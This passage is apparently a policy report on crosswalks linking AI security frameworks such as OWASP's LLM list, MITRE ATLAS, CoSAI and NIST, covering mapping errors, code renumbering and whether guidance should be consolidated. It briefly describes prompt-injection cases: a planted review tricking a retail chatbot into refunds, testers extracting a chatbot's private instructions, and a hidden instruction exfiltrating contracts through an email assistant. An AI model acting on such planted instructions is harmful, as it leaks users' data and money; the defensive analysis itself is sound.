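| CoSAI | 15 risks, eight controls and four frameworks | Codes, with some reasons in a separate document | November 2025 |
| Secure Controls Framework | NIST's generative AI profile and its own controls | Relationship type, reason and strength | 2026 |

### Who checks the links

On its industry crosswalk page, OWASP does not name reviewers or state how many links a second person has approved. It describes data validation in the initiative behind the crosswalk as automated and peer-reviewed, which leaves unclear how much of it people did. Version 2.0.0 came with a script that checks sections, web links and counts. Such a script can find a missing section, but it can't check whether a control addresses the risk beside it. Until OWASP publishes a count, a company should treat any link without a named reviewer as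 unreviewed.

The project's documentation is also inconsistent. For version 2.0.0, OWASP gives the number of frameworks as 17, 20 and 23 in different places. In a separate repository, OWASP describes a crosswalk of the same 41 entries to a different set of 21 frameworks, which includes MITRE ATT&CK but not the EU AI Act. These discrepancies suggest that nobody compared the descriptions before publishing them, though they don't prove that any link is wrong.

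GenAI Security Crosswalk's *Security Policy* lists wrong links, such as an incorrect article number for the EU AI Act, among the problems that people should report as security vulnerabilities. This helps only after a user has noticed the mistake.

Before adding any crosswalk to the page, NIST staff check only that it reflects the AI RMF accurately, links the framework to a resource that is free online and contains no advertising. These conditions don't require it to reflect the other document accurately. NIST doesn't seem to apply the condition on free resources strictly, because the page includes crosswalks to ISO/IEC 42001 and other standards that ISO sells.

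CoSAI is unusually open about its limits. In CoSAI's *Framework Mappings Style Guide*, it warns that no framework's maintainer has reviewed or approved its links. It also gives contributors strict rules:

- Include a link only if one sentence is enough to defend it.
- If a framework has no strong match, leave it out instead of choosing the nearest entry.
- Don't link to both an ATLAS technique and one of its sub-techniques.
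- Look again at any entry with more than four links to the same framework.

These rules should keep out many of the vague links that make a crosswalk look more complete than it is. However, CoSAI tells contributors to explain less obvious links in the discussion of the proposed change, not in the data file, so people who download the file get the codes without the explanations.

People who map medical terms have a more demanding procedure. *Validation and review*, by SNOMED International, which maintains a widely used clinical vocabulary, describes a method in which two or more people map each code independently. They agree only if they have chosen the same targets and relationship types, and a workshop or an adjudicator settles any conflict. In a full review, someone checks every row, preferably a person who did not help write the map. An AI security project would need at least twice the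 labor to produce its first draft this way, which is a lot to ask of volunteers. It could still use the procedure for a sample, or for the links that customers and auditors use most.

### Prompt injection in three crosswalks

The links for prompt injection depend on who made the crosswalk, even though it should be one of the easiest risks to map because so many frameworks have an entry with that name. CoSAI mapped it from its own risk catalogue, and Kiribuchi and colleagues mapped it while comparing attacks with NIST's taxonomy. *Cross-Framework Mapping*, by The Art of Service, a company that sells crosswalks, lists possible links between OWASP's Top 10 for web applications and OWASP's LLM list.

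| Source | What it links to prompt injection |
|---|---|
| CoSAI | AML.T0051 in ATLAS; LLM01 in OWASP's 2025 list; tampering and elevation of privilege in STRIDE |
| Kiribuchi and colleagues | Six NIST codes, including those for indirect prompt injection, compromised resources and prompt extraction |
| The Art of Service | Authentication failures in OWASP's web list, as an unreviewed candidate |

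The links between entries called "prompt injection" are uncontroversial, but sources disagree about related attacks. Suppose the retailer's testers get the chatbot to reveal its private instructions. Kiribuchi and colleagues would count this as prompt injection, while OWASP has a separate entry for it. CoSAI found only partial overlap between its own risks and that OWASP entry, so it recorded no match. A company that searched CoSAI's links for this problem would find nothing, even though OWASP lists it.

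CoSAI also links model evasion to OWASP's entry for prompt injection. In ATLAS, it links evasion to AML.T0015 and AML.T0043, and prompt injection to AML.T0051. An altered stop sign (evasion) and a planted product review (prompt injection) therefore share a code in OWASP but not in ATLAS. NIST's taxonomy also separates them. The OWASP link is hard to defend under CoSAI's own style guide, which allows links to OWASP's LLM list only for risks that are really about language-model applications. An image classifier misreading a road sign is not such a risk, so it would have been better to leave the link out.

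A less obvious gap in the STRIDE links is that CoSAI doesn't connect prompt injection to the information disclosure category, even though it says prompt injection can harm confidentiality and may expose data. If an attacker used a hidden instruction to steal contracts through an email assistant, someone working from these links would look at tampering and permissions and might miss the leak.

CoSAI's prompt injection entry deliberately has no link to the AI RMF. CoSAI links only its controls to the AI RMF, which describes what organizations should do and doesn't list threats.

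The Art of Service's candidate is the weakest of these links. Better authentication would not stop the refund trick, because the customer who triggers it may have logged in properly. The company says the candidates have not been reviewed, but someone who copied the free table into a spreadsheet could easily lose that warning. The company publishes no coverage figure for this pair and charges $299 for a reviewed crosswalk.

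Two crosswalks can also differ because they map to different documents. NIST's entry GV-1.3-001 lists factors for setting risk levels for generative AI. IMDA links it to two safety items in AI Verify, while the Secure Controls Framework records "No relationship" with its controls. Both could be right if AI Verify covers something that the framework's controls don't, or IMDA may have accepted looser matches. IMDA's table only pairs codes, so readers can't tell from it which explanation is correct.

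### How often published links are wrong

The same company has disclosed the largest set of errors of any publisher. The Art of Service's *What We Found Re-Judging 23,000 Control Mappings* describes how the company withdrew 72 crosswalks from sale and reassessed every link behind them. An automated process had produced all of the links. The company compared each one with both sets of controls, then tried to refute the surviving links in a second pass. It rejected 12,944 of 23,003 links, or 56%. Some of the rejected links had already counted toward coverage that customers had paid for.

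The company judged each link by whether an assessor would accept an organization's evidence for meeting one requirement as evidence for meeting the other. Most of the bad links joined controls that covered the same subject but failed this test.

For example, Germany's C5 security standard for cloud services requires providers to notify a customer within 72 hours when someone accesses the customer's data. The requirement's title, "Access to cloud customer data", sounds like a rule about restricting access, and the automated process had linked it to access restrictions in eight other frameworks. A provider could have excellent access restrictions and still violate the requirement by not notifying the customer.

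Another common mistake was to match a policy with the work it requires. For example, the retailer could have a written rule that people must approve large refunds and a software setting that enforces it, but evidence of one doesn't prove that the other exists. Such mix-ups accounted for 23% of the corrections in one framework.

The 56% figure applies only to the 72 crosswalks, which The Art of Service selected because they relied entirely on one automated process that it has since retired. A reviewer who sets out to refute links will find more errors, but may also reject some good ones. The company doesn't explain who or what judged the links, and nobody outside it appears to have checked the results. The company also benefits if customers distrust cheaper crosswalks. But it had little to gain from admitting that it had sold bad links, which makes the basic finding more credible.

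The figures for The Art of Service's current products are lower. It examined 65,733 candidate links for the 595 crosswalks on sale and removed 15,723 (24%) before release. That percentage doesn't show how many of the remaining links are wrong. Some errors probably remain, as they did among the links Farinha had already reviewed.

Some errors are visible to anyone who opens both documents. In the notes on its first set of links, CoSAI defines "MS" as the AI RMF's Manage function, but in its style guide it correctly lists MS as the old abbreviation for Measure. CoSAI links the cleaning of training data to MS-2.7, so a reader who relied on the notes would look for item 2.7 under Manage, where no such item exists.

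CoSAI also links its control for managing access to applications to MS-2.11, citing "Access controls and authentication". In the AI RMF, Measure 2.11 is about evaluating fairness and bias, so the link wouldn't help the retailer's auditor find out who can change the chatbot's permissions. An automated check of identifiers would accept the code because it has the right format. CoSAI describes these links as a best effort and invites corrections.

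### Whether mappers agree with each other

If two competent people often choose different links, a crosswalk partly reflects who made it. Hamer and colleagues' supply chain crosswalk provides some evidence that people can choose consistently, since the two researchers who extended it agreed on 411 of 437 candidates (94%).

That figure makes the task look easier than it is, because most of the candidates were not links and the two researchers could agree by rejecting them. When at least one researcher saw a link, the other also saw it between 67% and 75% of the time. The exact share depends on how their 26 disagreements were resolved. The team added 79 links in the end. If all 26 disputed candidates were rejected, both researchers had accepted 79 of the 105 candidates that at least one of them accepted, or 75%. If all 26 were accepted, both had accepted only 53 of 79, or 67%.

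This level of agreement is respectable for difficult judgments, but it comes from two people on one team who shared the same instructions. People in different organizations would probably agree less. Semitsu and colleagues' experts gave the same pair of documents quite different scores on security. If mappers also had to choose a relationship type, they could disagree about that too. Under SNOMED International's rule, a difference in type would count as a conflict even if both mappers had picked the same entry.

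Agreement also doesn't prove that a link is right, because two people who read only the title of the German cloud requirement would probably make the same mistake.

### What happened when OWASP renumbered its list

A correct crosswalk link can become wrong when a new edition renumbers the list it points to. The 2026 edition of OWASP's LLM list kept all ten categories from 2025 but reordered eight of them, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains. Because the codes follow the ranking, eight codes now refer to different categories. Only LLM01 (prompt injection) and LLM02 (sensitive information disclosure) stayed the same.

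| Code | Meaning in 2025 | Meaning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| LLM04 | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| LLM05 | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| LLM06 | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| LLM07 | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
| LLM09 | Misinformation | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
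| LLM10 | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

Suppose the retailer's testers wrote "LLM06" in a report in early 2026 because the chatbot could issue refunds of any size. An auditor who looks up that code in the current list will find unbounded consumption, which is excessive use of computing resources. The auditor may then check whether the retailer limits the length and number of requests. The retailer could pass that check even though its chatbot can still issue refunds of any size.

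The mistake is hard to notice because all of the old codes still exist. If OWASP had retired LLM06, the auditor's search would have failed and the auditor would have asked why. MITRE's numbering makes it less likely that an old crosswalk will send a user to the wrong entry. The usual problem with an old crosswalk to ATLAS is that it lacks techniques added since, so a user may miss something.

Software often identifies OWASP risks by codes that omit the list's year. AWS's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* describes a data field that accepts only the values LLM01 to LLM10 and gives the 2025 list as the reference. The year appears only in the documentation, so exported records may not include it. In version 2.0.0 of OWASP's crosswalk, programmers also look up entries by codes without a year, such as "LLM01". If a later version applied the same codes to the 2026 list, a program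 that looked up LLM06 could get a different risk after a routine update.

The simplest precaution is to put the year in the code. CoSAI requires contributors to write "LLM04:2025" instead of "LLM04". Its software still accepts the undated form so that older entries don't break before someone converts them. Reviewers therefore have to catch undated codes in new entries by eye. CoSAI's *Frameworks* also records which version of each outside framework the links refer to. For ATLAS, it is version 5.0.1, from October 2025.

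A dated code prevents misreading, but to update a link, someone still has to decide which 2026 entry corresponds to the 2025 one. For most of the eight, this may just mean changing the number. System prompt leakage (LLM07:2025) needs more care because, as Real Python notes, OWASP broadened it beyond the system prompt when renaming it hidden context exposure (LLM08:2026). A control that protects only the system prompt might have fully addressed the 2025 entry, but it addresses only part of the 2026 one.

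Conversion tables can help people interpret old reports. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) traces the codes through the 2023, 2025 and 2026 editions. In 2023, LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure, which differs from its meaning in both later editions. In an undated report, LLM06 could therefore mean any of three risks.

Rules for updating a crosswalk matter as much as the format of its codes. For version 2.0.0, OWASP set up software that checks the source lists and frameworks every week and opens a task when it finds something new. This makes it harder to overlook a new edition, but a person still has to review the affected links. NIST keeps its January 2023 crosswalk to the final draft of ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on managing AI risk, but labels it "superseded" and lists the revised version from August 2025, so a company with an old copy can see that it needs a new one. The revision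 came more than two and a half years after the original, though, and OWASP has published two new editions of its LLM list in about the same length of time.

### What a crosswalk can support

Searching is the safest use of a crosswalk because a person will read the result before acting on it. If a link takes the retailer's developer from excessive agency to an access control, they can see within a few minutes whether it fits, so a wrong link wastes little time. A missing link is more serious because the developer may conclude that no control exists, so it is sensible to try a second crosswalk or search the framework directly.

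Crosswalks are also useful for finding gaps, especially if the mapper has recorded searches that found no match, as the Secure Controls Framework does. But an empty field in CoSAI's links may only mean that the mappers weren't sure, so a company would have to check for itself before treating it as a gap.

A single coverage percentage is less informative, because coverage depends on the direction of the mapping. The Art of Service calculates that evidence for SP 800-53 satisfies 35% of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, while evidence for the GDPR satisfies only 4.3% of SP 800-53. The difference is plausible, because many SP 800-53 controls help with the GDPR's security requirements, but complying with a law about personal data provides little evidence for most of a detailed security catalogue. The directions are easy to confuse. The company itself seems to do so when it explains the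 4.3% by pointing out that SP 800-53 has almost nothing on matters such as consent. That gap would limit the 35% instead.

The percentage also depends on how specific the target's wording is. The company finds coverage of 50% to 79% for frameworks that describe broad outcomes, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and 15% to 33% for catalogues that specify exact settings. An organization could therefore raise its score by choosing a vaguer target, without improving its security.

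A company that wants to rely on a crosswalk for more than searching can check a random sample of its links. Checking 30 links would take an hour at two minutes each. If about 9.5% of the crosswalk's links were wrong, a sample of 30 would have a 5% chance of containing no errors (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05). Finding no errors is therefore good evidence that fewer than about one link in ten is wrong, but it can't show that the crosswalk is free of errors.

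Even a perfect crosswalk can't prove compliance, because it describes documents, not the company's systems. A correct link from excessive agency to least privilege shows where the retailer should look, but the chatbot's account may still have unlimited access. Some organizations that publish mappings make this clear. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, calls the mapping from its generative AI controls to a set of detection rules "one-way and lossy". It adds that the rules are adjacent to a control's aim but not equivalent to the control.

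The scoring tool in version 2.0.0 of OWASP's crosswalk shows how easily people could confuse the two. Users select the frameworks they have implemented and see their coverage. If a score is based only on these selections, OWASP labels it "Self-Assessed" and unvalidated. The highest level, "Tool-Validated", requires evidence such as test results for at least 20 of the 41 entries, so the retailer could reach it without testing its chatbot for excessive agency. An auditor would still need to inspect the permissions on the chatbot's account and try to get a refund without returning anything.

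## Should the guidance be consolidated?

Consolidation can mean replacing several frameworks with one, or keeping them but giving them a common base, such as one set of attack names or one control catalogue. A common base is easier to agree on because no publisher has to withdraw a document, but readers still have as many documents as before.

### The case for a common scheme

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* argues that a common risk language would let organizations describe incidents consistently and share reports with each other. If a bank files a theft of contracts under "exfiltration" and an insurer files an identical theft under "prompt injection", anyone who combines their records could miss that both companies were attacked in the same way.

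Agreeing on names would solve only part of the problem. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing, evidence collection and the division of responsibility among model developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. A shared vocabulary wouldn't settle whether the retailer or the company that built its model should report the refund trick.

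Cisco similarly argues that buyers could compare products if everyone tested for the same attacks in the same way. This depends more on using the same tests than on using the same names for attacks. Two vendors could each report stopping 95% of indirect prompt injections when one had tried 20 old attacks and the other 2,000 new ones.

Consolidation could also save work, since CSET found enough repetition in 52 documents to merge thousands of recommendations into 258. But even with a merged document, the retailer's auditor, certifier and customer could each still ask for evidence about the chatbot's permissions unless they accepted each other's findings. Schiff recommends mutual recognition agreements, under which countries accept each other's standards and certificates. Where two schemes match only in part, the agreement could identify the requirements that differ, and a company would have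 to prove only that it meets those. Schiff considers this approach highly underused.

The most urgent argument for consolidation comes from Roberts, writing for Zenity, who warns that the groups working separately on AI agent identity and authorization could produce incompatible protocols that "lock in before anyone reconciles them". This is a better argument for common protocols than for a common list of attacks, because the retailer can keep two lists and translate between them. But if a customer's purchasing agent proves its identity in one way and the retailer's software accepts only another, the two can't do business until someone changes the software. Agreeing early is also risky, because the groups could settle on a weak design before anyone has much experience with agents.

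### The case for keeping several

Testers need to know how an attack works, auditors need controls they can check, and boards want to know what an attack could cost. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* calls this a "Tower of Babel" problem and proposes a single taxonomy to solve it. These different needs are also a reason to keep separate documents, since a board member has no use for a list of sub-techniques. The documents could still share codes, so that the tester's report and the board's loss estimate clearly refer to the same problem.

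Priorities are harder to share than codes. In its preliminary Cyber AI Profile, NIST gave each security outcome one of three priority levels. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, says the agency would prefer to drop them. Priorities differ between, for example, healthcare and retail, and an organization that combined two profiles might have to reconcile their priorities. A low rating could also make it harder for a security team to get money for something its organization badly needs. If NIST drops the levels, a company that wants to know where to start will still need a ranked list such as OWASP's.

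Different update speeds are another reason to keep several documents. MITRE updates ATLAS monthly, while ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years. Schiff attributes the slow pace of formal standards to the broad consultation that gives them legitimacy. He suggests publishing interim versions every six or 12 months, with clear dates and version numbers, but concedes that frequent changes could make standards less predictable and reduce confidence in them. Another solution is to keep two documents with different purposes, a stable standard that requires tests against known attacks and ATLAS, which the standard would refer to for the current list.

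A single scheme would also spread its own mistakes. Cisco's taxonomy, for instance, uses the code OB-002 for data theft and OB-005 for system manipulation in the main text, but in the appendix that lists all the codes, OB-002 means jailbreak and OB-005 means persistence. Two analysts who relied on different parts of the paper could therefore give the same theft different codes. When several schemes exist, a disagreement between them can alert people to a mistake. This protection is limited because the publishers share contributors. Zenity, for example, has worked with both MITRE and OWASP.

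The last objection is about who would control the guidance. Schiff warns that when lawmakers leave decisions to standards bodies, responsibility moves from publicly accountable legislators to relatively opaque organizations, some of which industry may have captured. The owner of a scheme may also have to change it for reasons unrelated to security, as NIST did when it switched to the term "Super Intelligence". If the whole field had depended on NIST's taxonomy, companies in other countries would have had to adopt the term or maintain their own translation. A body in which many countries vote would be harder for one government to redirect, but it would probably be slower.

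### New taxonomies that cover everything

Cisco's taxonomy, published in December 2025, has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. Cisco doesn't try to list the procedures below these, meaning the exact steps and tools of an attack, because they change too quickly. Separate lists cover 22 supply chain threats and 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools.

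Cisco's main novelty is its 25 categories of harmful content, such as hate speech and unauthorized medical advice, which it includes alongside attacks, while MITRE and OWASP concentrate on the attack. If someone uses a jailbreak to make a chatbot write malware, an analyst can record both the method and the result in Cisco's scheme.

Cisco compares its framework with ATLAS, NIST's attack taxonomy, OWASP's lists and guidelines from AI companies on seven dimensions. It rates its own framework "Yes" on all seven and gives none of the others more than one "Yes". But Cisco chose the dimensions, and several match the principles it used to design its framework. At least one rating looks too harsh. Cisco gives ATLAS "No" for systems with multiple agents and tools, although MITRE had added techniques for agents to ATLAS three months earlier.

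Cisco calls the existing frameworks valuable and doesn't ask anyone to withdraw them, so for now its taxonomy is one more alongside them. The email theft that already had ten entries in other schemes also fits Cisco's AITech-1.2 (indirect prompt injection) and AISubtech-8.2.3 (data exfiltration via agent tooling). Schiff illustrates the general problem with an *xkcd* cartoon in which people try to replace 14 competing standards with a single one and end up with 15.

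The *Standardized Threat Taxonomy*, published a month before Cisco's, has the narrower purpose of helping companies estimate their losses from threats. It sorts 53 threats into nine domains and links each domain to kinds of loss, such as legal costs or damage to reputation. A company can then estimate how often a threat will occur and what it will cost, and run a simulation to decide how much to set aside. For the refund trick, the retailer would estimate the number of successful attempts per year and the size of each refund. ATLAS and OWASP's lists don't link threats to losses in this way, so the taxonomy could be useful even if it replaces neither.

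Its main test was whether 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database would fit, and all of them did. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the domains are so broad:

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| The other six domains | 9 | 7% |

"Misuse" includes prompt injection, deepfakes, disinformation and employees' use of unapproved AI. The test shows that every incident fit a category, but not that two people would choose the same category for it. The paper reports no check of whether they would.

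The word "misuse" also shows how a unified taxonomy can add to the confusion. The *Standardized Threat Taxonomy* classes the refund trick as misuse, but NIST uses the word more narrowly and classes the trick as an integrity violation. For either new taxonomy to replace the older ones, MITRE, NIST and OWASP would have to drop their own categories or rewrite them to match, and neither Cisco nor a single researcher can make them do that.

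### What helped a common format spread

Ordinary cybersecurity offers a more encouraging precedent. Structured Threat Information eXpression (STIX) is a machine-readable language for describing cyber threats, and Trusted Automated eXchange of Intelligence Information (TAXII) is a way to send those descriptions between organizations. Cisco calls the pair one of the most mature and widely adopted ways to exchange threat information, and proposes adding fields for AI threats such as model poisoning and prompt injection.

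Cisco doesn't explain why the pair succeeded, but the design suggests some reasons. STIX standardizes the form of a report but lets it refer to entries in outside catalogues, so organizations can keep their own labels instead of all adopting one list of attacks. They also benefit immediately, because security software can read a partner's report without someone retyping it. A standards consortium, OASIS, maintains both specifications, so companies don't have to depend on a competitor.

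An AI incident report could work the same way. The retailer would record what happened, when, and which system was involved, then attach the ATLAS and NIST codes for indirect prompt injection and the dated OWASP entry. Someone who used only one of these schemes could still find the report.

This would require less agreement than a single taxonomy, but the publishers would still have to keep old codes available and state which edition each code came from. Companies would also need a reason to report attacks, because victims may want to keep them quiet even if a common format makes sharing easier.

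### NIST's additions to existing frameworks

NIST is adding AI material to two frameworks that many organizations already use, as its audience asked. The agency received more than 1,400 comments on the preliminary Cyber AI Profile, and reports that people consulted on the project consistently "felt strongly" that it should build on existing practices rather than create something new for AI.

The profile follows the structure of the Cybersecurity Framework. For each outcome in that framework, NIST explains what changes when an organization uses AI, defends itself with AI or faces attackers who use it. Sometimes nothing changes. NIST's example is that encrypting stored model weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. An experienced security team could therefore skip much of the profile and read only the entries that are new.

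That works only if readers understand what a skipped entry means. In the preliminary draft, NIST marked such entries "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Some commenters found the phrase ambiguous, and others worried that it could hide risks particular to language models. NIST's preferred replacement is "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." It also considered a longer definition with a reminder to apply usual safeguards to AI components, integrations and outputs, but preferred one without it. The longer definition would have been safer for a company like the retailer, which may have strict rules for employees' accounts but never have thought to apply them to a chatbot.

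The control overlays are more detailed. An overlay for single agents could take least privilege from SP 800-53, explain how it applies to an agent's tools, and specify what an organization should document. The retailer's auditor could keep using familiar control numbers and wouldn't need to translate the AI advice into them, because it would already be attached to the control that the auditor checks.

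Both projects are still far from complete:

| Project | Published so far | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile, now the Cyber SI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | "Reviewing Comments" in November 2026 |
| Control overlays, now called COSIS | Concept paper, August 2025; annotated outline for predictive AI, January 2026 | Five overlays planned; no full draft listed as of October 20, 2026 |

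When NIST released the preliminary profile, it planned to publish an initial public draft in 2026, with more resources mapped to the Cybersecurity Framework. It held three working sessions in April and May, but in November its *Cyber SI Profile* page still had only the preliminary draft.

The overlays could also be partly out of date when they appear. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists the 2025 edition of the agency's attack taxonomy as a source. Two of the five overlays will cover agents, but that edition has no separate codes for them. The draft new edition that Vassilev and colleagues released in November 2026 adds an index of attacks on agents. NIST would do better to build the agent overlays on the new edition, even if that delays them.

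Neither project would reduce the number of frameworks. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that the profile adds AI priorities to the Cybersecurity Framework without replacing anything. The firm also thinks that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could come to treat the profile as a benchmark. If they did, companies would have a strong reason to follow it first, and some of the competing guidance might lose readers even if no one withdrew it.

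### From a UK code to a European standard

The UK has gone furthest in turning government guidance into a formal standard, working through ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The UK and US cyber agencies publish their joint guidelines |
| Summer 2024 | The UK government asks for views on a draft code of practice |
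| January 2025 | It publishes a voluntary code and an implementation guide, and plans to submit both to ETSI |
| 2025 | ETSI issues a technical specification, TS 104 223 |
| December 2025 | ETSI issues a European Standard, EN 304 223 |

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led the work with the country's cyber agency. After the consultation, the government added a principle on the end of a system's life, which covers shutting the system down and transferring ownership of a model or its training data. ETSI kept that stage in its standard, which sets out 13 principles for design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life.

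The route also drew on the knowledge of a volunteer community. According to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, DSIT commissioned the implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. DSIT and the cyber agency reviewed each version.

Scott Cadzow, who chairs ETSI's committee on securing AI, calls the standard a step toward "a common, rigorous foundation" in Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. The standard has some practical advantages. ETSI (2026) describes its contents as baseline requirements, which are easier to check than general advice. The text is free, so anyone can verify a crosswalk link to it, unlike a link to ISO/IEC 27090. The published code became a European Standard in less than a year, so formal standardization can be quick when a committee starts from a finished text.

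The standard has limited legal force. The Estonian standards body, EVS, adopted it as a national standard from December 31, 2025, but EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) lists no EU directive or regulation connected with it. A company that follows the standard therefore can't assume it has met the EU AI Act's security requirements.

Whether this route reduces duplication depends on what happens to the earlier documents. DSIT (2025) promised to update the UK code and guide to mirror ETSI's versions. Companies would then have two documents with the same content, which is much easier for them than two that differ. In January 2026, the UK trade association techUK still expected the change "soon" (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, 2026). The 2023 guidelines are a separate problem because the Five Eyes agencies were still recommending them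 in May 2026, even though ETSI's standard builds on them.

OWASP's AI Exchange is similarly connected to ISO through its liaison with the ISO/IEC 27090 project. A liaison organization can offer comments and text, but national standards bodies vote on the result. ISO doesn't mark who contributed each passage, so a reader of ISO/IEC 27090 can't tell how much came from the Exchange. The liaison may have made the two documents more consistent, but OWASP still publishes the Exchange separately, so a company has both to consider.

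### Coordination without a merger

Roberts concludes that the field needs "coordination, not consolidation", because several of the 18 initiatives in Zenity's map do different things well. The proposal has three parts:

- Each initiative would publish its goals, how it plans to meet them and how it works with the others.
- The two organizations called AI-ISAC would agree on a joint arrangement, or at least publish a memorandum on who does what.
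- The six agent initiatives outside China would get a small coordinating body, which would track their work and point out duplication early.

The coordinating body would not write standards. Roberts also suggests simpler versions, such as a shared registry or a standing liaison. In a registry, each group could list the problem it is working on, the document it plans to produce and the expected date. If the Coalition for Secure AI and OWASP were both drafting rules for agent identity, they could compare drafts before companies built software around either one.

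Roberts wants industry to run the body because NIST's consensus process already struggles to keep up with agents. But NIST would still have to take part, since its Agent Standards Initiative is one of the six. Google, Microsoft and other companies that belong to several of the groups are in the best position to start because their employees already see more than one set of drafts. Roberts notes that nobody currently has the job. A coordinator without authority couldn't make a group stop, and a registry that nobody updated would add another unreliable document.

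Schiff suggests that standards bodies sign formal agreements to work together, share drafts, let each other copy text and encourage people to join parallel committees. In one such project, IEEE is already combining its own certification program, a specification by the German engineering association VDE and a framework called Positive AI into a joint specification for evaluating trustworthy AI. This comes closer to a merger than a registry would, because the participants have to agree on the wording.

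None of these proposals is likely to bring in China. Roberts leaves China's standards committee, TC260, out of the plan for a coordinating body because its work is so separate from the other initiatives. ISO is the most plausible place for common text, since China's national standards body is a member. But China could adopt an ISO standard and keep its own requirements, and a company selling there would then have to follow both.

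### What an organization can do on its own

Schiff's other remedy doesn't require publishers to agree. An organization can look for a set of frameworks that is good enough rather than perfect. Schiff calls this "satisficing", a term from decision theory, and suggests choosing frameworks based on sector and use, what customers and affected people expect, and whether credible outsiders check compliance. The advice is about AI governance in general, but it applies easily to security.

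The organization then adds frameworks in layers, starting with a broad one for managing risk, then standards for its industry or technology, and finally practical tools such as checklists. Schiff's example is the Coalition for Health AI, which mapped its blueprint for trustworthy AI to NIST's AI RMF and then began developing a guide, a template for describing models and a public registry. An organization with an urgent problem can start with the tools and choose the broad framework later.

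For the retailer, the broad layer would be ISO/IEC 42001, because a customer has asked for it. The middle layer could be OWASP's lists for language models and agents. The practical layer would include approval for large refunds, a check that the goods came back, and a test with a planted review before each release. The retailer could skip Cisco's taxonomy unless a customer used its codes.

Schiff admits that this approach addresses some risks less fully and that organizations could use it as an excuse to do the minimum. It also tends to favor whoever has the most influence over the organization. The business customer can insist on a certificate, while a shopper whose address the chatbot might reveal has no say in which frameworks the retailer chooses. Schiff advises organizations to deliberately consider less powerful groups. The retailer could do this by listing the harms to shoppers, including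 accidents, that its chosen documents leave out and making someone responsible for each.
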